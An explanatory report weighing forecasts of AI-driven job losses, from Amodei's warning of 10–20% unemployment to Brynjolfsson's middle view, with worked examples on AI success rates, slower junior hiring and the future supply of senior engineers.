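Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organizations change. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but new drugs still need years of clinical trials.

Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *AI*, the Budget Lab at Yale makes a similar comparison with office computers, which became common only about a decade after their release.

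Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Chicago Booth Review. But people can start using a tool long before their employer reorganizes around it, and workers still use AI in only a small share of working hours.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, puts more weight on what AI still can't do. In a July 2026 essay he called its abilities "stubbornly jagged", Lichtenberg reports, because O\*NET lists no occupation in which Claude handles every task. The remaining tasks, such as dealing with people face to face, limit how much AI can raise productivity. They also make the people who can do them more valuable, according to 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay.

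"I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," McCrory wrote of AI's effect. According to 新智元, evidence against his view would be unemployment rising faster in AI-exposed jobs than in others, or human expertise becoming less valuable to people who work with agents. Few participants in this debate make such a clear prediction. The unemployment test could miss serious job losses, though, since even a severe slump among coders would barely move the rate for all exposed workers.

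### Right about the machines, wrong about the jobs

Fear that machines will take people's jobs is much older than AI. According to Chicago Booth Review, Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she feared it would turn her subjects into beggars. In 1965, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of doing "any work a man can do".

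Recent forecasts have come mostly from people who run AI companies. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that Meta and its competitors would probably have an AI that year that could work as "a sort of mid-level engineer". In February 2026, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman predicted "human-level performance on most if not all professional tasks" within 12 to 18 months, according to Newport, in *Why Isn’t AI Taking Our Jobs?*

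| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any human work | 1985 | They couldn't |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI reads scans better than radiologists, so training them should stop | 2021 to 2026 | Hundreds of AI imaging tools, and a shortage of radiologists |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | An AI that works like a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Coding agents spread, and developer employment kept growing |
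| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go, with unemployment of 10% to 20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI matches people at most professional tasks | February to August 2027 | Not yet due |
| McCrory, July 2026 | AI doesn't noticeably raise unemployment | July 2027 | Not yet due |

Simon was wrong about the technology. Hinton was largely right about it but treated reading scans as if it were a radiologist's whole job. Zuckerberg may have been only about a year early, given what the best coding agents can now do, but companies still employ mid-level engineers.

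This record of failed predictions is a reason to distrust forecasts of job losses based only on what AI can do. It is weaker evidence that the current alarm is false, because people who collect failed predictions leave out the jobs that did vanish, such as telephone operator. Simon's failed prediction is also weak evidence about today, because the machines of 1985 could do hardly any office work.

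### What AI companies gain from bold claims

A commentary in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) suggests AI leaders may have "bought too deeply into their own marketing materials". Investors have reason to pay more for a company whose product could replace expensive staff. Scherer (2026) points out in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh* that Anthropic has nearly $1 trillion in future spending commitments to cover. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company valued the world's knowledge work in 2025 at more than $40 trillion.

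Scherer takes this to mean that Anthropic thinks its technology could do virtually all of that work. This reading goes too far, because the filing describes making knowledge workers "meaningfully more productive". But a company with such large bills gains if investors believe AI will take on much of what office workers do.

AI investors can also gain from reassuring people, since public anger could lead to taxes and regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a major investor in AI, takes the opposite view from Amodei in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*. OpenAI's Sam Altman now doubts that AI will cause a jobs apocalypse, according to Machine Learning Times. Smith thinks AI leaders who have changed their message may be sincere, because they have seen how slowly companies adopt their products.

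Commercial interest is therefore a reason to check what AI executives say in either direction, and it can't tell us whether they are right.

### What Amodei predicted

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast of large losses in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published on May 28, 2025. He warned that AI could eliminate "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The jobs at risk were in technology, finance, law, consulting and other office professions. He described a future he thought very possible, in which cancer is cured, the economy grows 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs".

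Amodei said of workers, "Most of them are unaware that this is about to happen." He told people who accused him of hype to ask themselves what would follow if he was right. He also proposed a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models, which he noted would be against his own economic interest.

Losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs would not be enough to raise unemployment to 20%, the upper end of the forecast. Even if nobody who lost one of these jobs found other work, entry-level white-collar jobs would have to make up about 12% of the labor force for unemployment to rise from 4.2% to 10%, and about 32% for it to reach 20%. Their actual share is far below 32%, so the upper end also requires heavy losses among experienced or manual workers.

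Lichtenberg reports that Amodei has since restated his view several times, with varying emphasis. In a January 2026 essay, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that could create a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay. In May, he said that if AI did 90% of a job, the remaining 10% would expand to fill people's time and make them about ten times as productive. In June, he suggested that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. He also told Fox News that "we may indeed have a serious employment crisis on our hands", according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI*.

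The May remark describes AI that does most of a job, while the January essay describes AI that can do all of it. He could believe the first comes before the second. Without dates or probabilities for each stage, though, almost any employment figures before 2030 would fit what he has said.

In *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, Anthropic's own economists estimate unemployment under several scenarios, and it stays within its historical range unless growth is faster than anything on record. In the scenario the company calls "substantial", AI is used for 12% of tasks and unemployment in 2030 is 4.6%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work and unemployment reaches almost 12%, which is still only near the bottom of Amodei's range.

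The economists give no probabilities for these scenarios. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* reports that about 10% of survey respondents gave answers that match the extreme scenario. It also warns that the model leaves out recessions and government responses.

### Economists outside the AI companies

Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to early 2017, with a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with today's AI could do most of what the council did then. He also thinks that AI, directed by senior colleagues, could do 95% of his own job as a junior staffer there in the 1990s, with the other 5% including tasks such as fetching a clean tie for the economist Joseph Stiglitz.

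Furman doesn't think seniority or intelligence protects anyone. He considers the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers safe because the job is largely meetings, speeches and testimony to Congress. Many of the council's senior economists mostly analyze data and write on a computer, so he considers them more replaceable than junior staff at the neighboring National Economic Council, who run meetings and build coalitions. By the same reasoning, a developer who spends the week with customers would be safer than a more talented one who writes code from written specifications.

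Furman knows the work well, but he admits that his thought experiment contains almost no data. Reproducing old reports is also easier than deciding which new ones a president needs. He claims only that his view is "not so obviously wrong", and he worries that "unrealistic denials of risks and tradeoffs" will stop people from facing what may be coming.

Many other economists take the long-run risk seriously. Those in Karger and colleagues' study expected rapid AI progress to cut labor force participation sharply by 2050, but that is 20 years after Amodei's deadline.

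Furman disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues about what AI can already do. He built a program that turns a short prompt into an economics paper in two to ten hours, and he thinks such papers are decent. When Kapoor's team had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The two tests involve different fields and probably different standards. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work. Code is easy to verify, so their caution applies less to coding than to the rest of a developer's job.

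### Why rapid improvement could matter suddenly

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

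Improvement of this kind can make no difference to employers for a while and then a large one. Suppose a person needs ten hours to do a project, and one hour to check whether an AI has done it properly. If the AI fails, the person does the project from scratch. Ignoring what the AI costs, the time per project is:

hours = 1 + (1 − success rate) × 10

| AI success rate | Hours of human work for 100 projects |
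|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 |
| 2.5% | 1,075 |
| 10% | 1,000 |
| 41.3% | 687 |
| 90% | 200 |

At 2.5%, using the AI wastes time. It breaks even at 10%, and at 41.3% it saves almost a third of the work. An employer who tried it in 2025 and saw no benefit could reach a very different conclusion a year later. Similarly, Furman suggests that people who still complain that AI invents facts or repackages Wikipedia may be describing tools from a year or two ago.

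The example also shows why a high score doesn't translate directly into lost jobs. Someone still has to check every project, which may take much longer than an hour. Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs because they come with a description of what the client wants and end with a finished product.

People who want to reassure the public and people who want to warn it sometimes cite the same evidence, such as Anthropic's finding that people use Claude for far fewer computing tasks than AI could speed up. Machine Learning Times presents this as a sign that AI has fallen short of expectations. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, takes it to mean that a severe white-collar recession is still possible. The gap between current use and potential use doesn't by itself show how quickly it will close.

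### Losses that start with hiring

Axios reports that Amodei and others expect companies to stop creating jobs first, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace the workers they still have. Axios itself asks managers to explain why AI won't be doing a job before it approves the position.

The first two steps of Amodei's account look a lot like what has happened to young workers at American companies, and layoff counts don't capture either one. Lichtenberg argues that if AI were replacing entry-level analysts and lawyers at the pace Amodei described, unemployment should already be rising faster in occupations exposed to AI than in others. That is a reasonable objection to the last step of Amodei's account, but it has little bearing on the earlier ones.

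Slower hiring doesn't prove that the last step will follow. A company might need fewer beginners and still keep all its experienced staff, which is roughly what the Stanford data show so far.

### Who will train the next senior engineers?

Fewer junior jobs now could mean too few experienced engineers later. In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) investigated how this might happen by interviewing 14 people in South Korea in March 2026. Six were engineers with at least six years' experience, and eight were students or recent graduates preparing to enter the profession.

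Most of the senior engineers said that AI let them do the routine coding, early debugging and documentation they would once have given to juniors. One startup founder had let many juniors go in late 2025 and reported "no impact whatsoever". When asked, he couldn't think of anything a junior could do better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription.

The senior engineers had also learned through those small jobs. "The cost of code generation is so cheap," said one, while the cost of checking it was "so expensive". Another said that seniors are people who know how work should not be done. Seniors learned this by making mistakes, and the students said they now made fewer. One student got the same grade in two university courses but felt that he had learned much more in one, while in the other he had mainly become better at using ChatGPT.

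Many of them couldn't realistically avoid AI. The same student had tried to do assignments on his own, but classmates who used ChatGPT were getting nearly perfect scores, so he eventually gave in. Another student said the professors knew and none told the class to stop.

In the Philadelphia Inquirer commentary, the economist Alex Imas says that questions about an economy with advanced AI should start with what becomes scarce. If code is plentiful but sound judgment about it is scarce, senior engineers should do well. But if junior engineers no longer get the practice that builds that judgment, it may become even scarcer, and those who missed the practice won't benefit.

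A cut in junior hiring would take years to cause a shortage of senior engineers. Suppose an industry needs 1,000 new senior engineers a year, and half of all juniors become seniors after six years. It must then hire 2,000 juniors a year. If it hired only 1,600 in 2023, it will get 800 new seniors in 2029. If employers notice the shortage only then and hire more juniors, they won't have the missing seniors until 2035. Each company also has a reason to leave training to others, because competitors can hire its juniors after it has paid for their training and mistakes.

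Yu and Moon's study can't show how common any of this is. They found participants through their own contacts, and none of the juniors had started their careers, so the accounts of junior work come from seniors. Students who feel they are learning less may be mistaken. One engineer at a large company said that juniors there did much the same work as before, with AI as an extra tool. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programs may protect juniors at such companies, but one account is weak evidence for that.

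Better AI could also make the shortage less important. One senior engineer expected children who grow up building things with AI to start work "at a senior level". If agents learn to check code reliably, companies will need fewer senior engineers. That would solve the training problem, but it would also make experienced engineers easier to replace.

### Brynjolfsson's middle view

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who leads the Stanford study of young workers, thinks both sides are partly right. "There is still no sign of economy-wide job destruction," he told the Washington Post in an August 2026 interview, excerpted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). He expects far more capable AI by 2030, faster productivity growth and an unemployment rate that "looks unremarkable". He also expects companies to keep wanting experienced workers such as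 senior coders.

But he calls the harm to beginners "real, persistent and widening", and says the labor market is "closing the on-ramp for people starting their careers". Like Yu and Moon, he warns that companies that don't hire juniors won't have experienced people when they need them. He also mentions one company that uses AI to train young employees faster, so AI could create some opportunities to learn even as it removes others.

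David Autor of MIT is also optimistic about work overall. MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* quotes him as saying, "Technology automates, it complements and it creates new expertise and new work." McCrory is closer to Brynjolfsson than the headlines about his essay suggest. He accepts that young people are finding it harder to get jobs exposed to AI, but thinks much of the reason may be that the American job market has cooled more since 2022 than in any earlier period without a recession.

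Some apparent disagreements are about wording. Brynjolfsson says productivity growth is having its best sustained run since the late 1990s, while Machine Learning Times complains that it has been slower than in the technology boom of those years. Both can be true, because Brynjolfsson is comparing the present with the weak years since the boom, and Machine Learning Times is comparing it with the boom itself.

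The middle view best fits the employment data so far, including the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. But Brynjolfsson's forecast for 2030 depends as much on judgment as Amodei's does.

### This year or 2030?

McCrory's forecast runs to July 2027 and Amodei's to May 2030, so both could come true. For unemployment to reach 10% by Amodei's deadline, it would have to rise by an average of about 1.5 percentage points a year from June 2026. A steady rise caused by AI would prove McCrory wrong by next summer, but both would be right if unemployment didn't rise until 2028 and companies then cut jobs quickly.

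Smith allows for that possibility. He bets that people will always have jobs keeping AI agents on track, but he says nobody knows how long the present calm will last. He firmly claims that mass job loss isn't happening now and doesn't seem to be coming soon.

Amodei and Brynjolfsson disagree about 2030. American unemployment reached 10% in 2009, so that figure is within the historical range, but it is still unusually high.

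### All workers or beginners?

The unemployment rate can stay normal even when the job market for beginners is terrible. People aged 22 to 25 made up about 7% of the workers in the Stanford team's payroll sample. If half of them lost their jobs and found nothing else, unemployment would rise by less than four percentage points. The actual losses are far smaller, and many young people who can't get an office job find other work.

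People who say AI hasn't damaged the labor market and people who say it is ruining computer science graduates' prospects may be looking at the same data. They disagree only if they claim that one group's experience represents everyone's. Smith and Brynjolfsson disagree more substantially, because Smith has questioned whether AI has hurt graduates at all.

### Does capability or adoption set the pace?

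Axios expected companies to switch from people to machines "the second" the technology could match human performance. Kapoor and colleagues expect organizations to take much longer. The adoption of GitHub Copilot partly supports Kapoor and colleagues. More than a third of the companies in Raymond and Dillon's study still hadn't bought it after two and a half years, although developers needed little training to start.

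Slow adoption probably protects workers least in software, because developers can start using an agent so easily. A hospital or bank has to satisfy regulators and connect AI to old systems first. An agent that can operate a company's existing software the way an employee does could remove some of these obstacles, which is one reason better capabilities might also speed up adoption. Smith suspects instead that as AI acts more independently, users will find it less reliable and more people will be needed to watch it.

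### How much proof should come before preparation?

People with very different forecasts want some of the same things from government. Amodei says "the first step is warn". Brynjolfsson thinks "we must act now" and wants to change a tax system that, in his view, pushes companies to replace workers with machines. Kapoor and colleagues expect slow change but still call for major reforms to institutions and more resilience, which they think society will need however quickly jobs change.

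They differ more on how much to do before the evidence is clear. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) starts with the ability to detect disruption as it develops, which would be useful even if no disruption came. A universal basic income is much harder to justify as a precaution, because it would be very expensive if Smith turned out to be right. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) argues for targeted measures that governments can adjust, on the grounds that AI will affect some workers much more than others. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts a broader mix of measures into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts".

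Waiting for proof makes the most sense where governments can respond quickly. If unemployment jumps, Congress can extend benefits within weeks, as it did in 2020. Missed training is harder to make up, because by the time a shortage of senior engineers is visible in the data, the people who might have filled it will have spent years in other careers.
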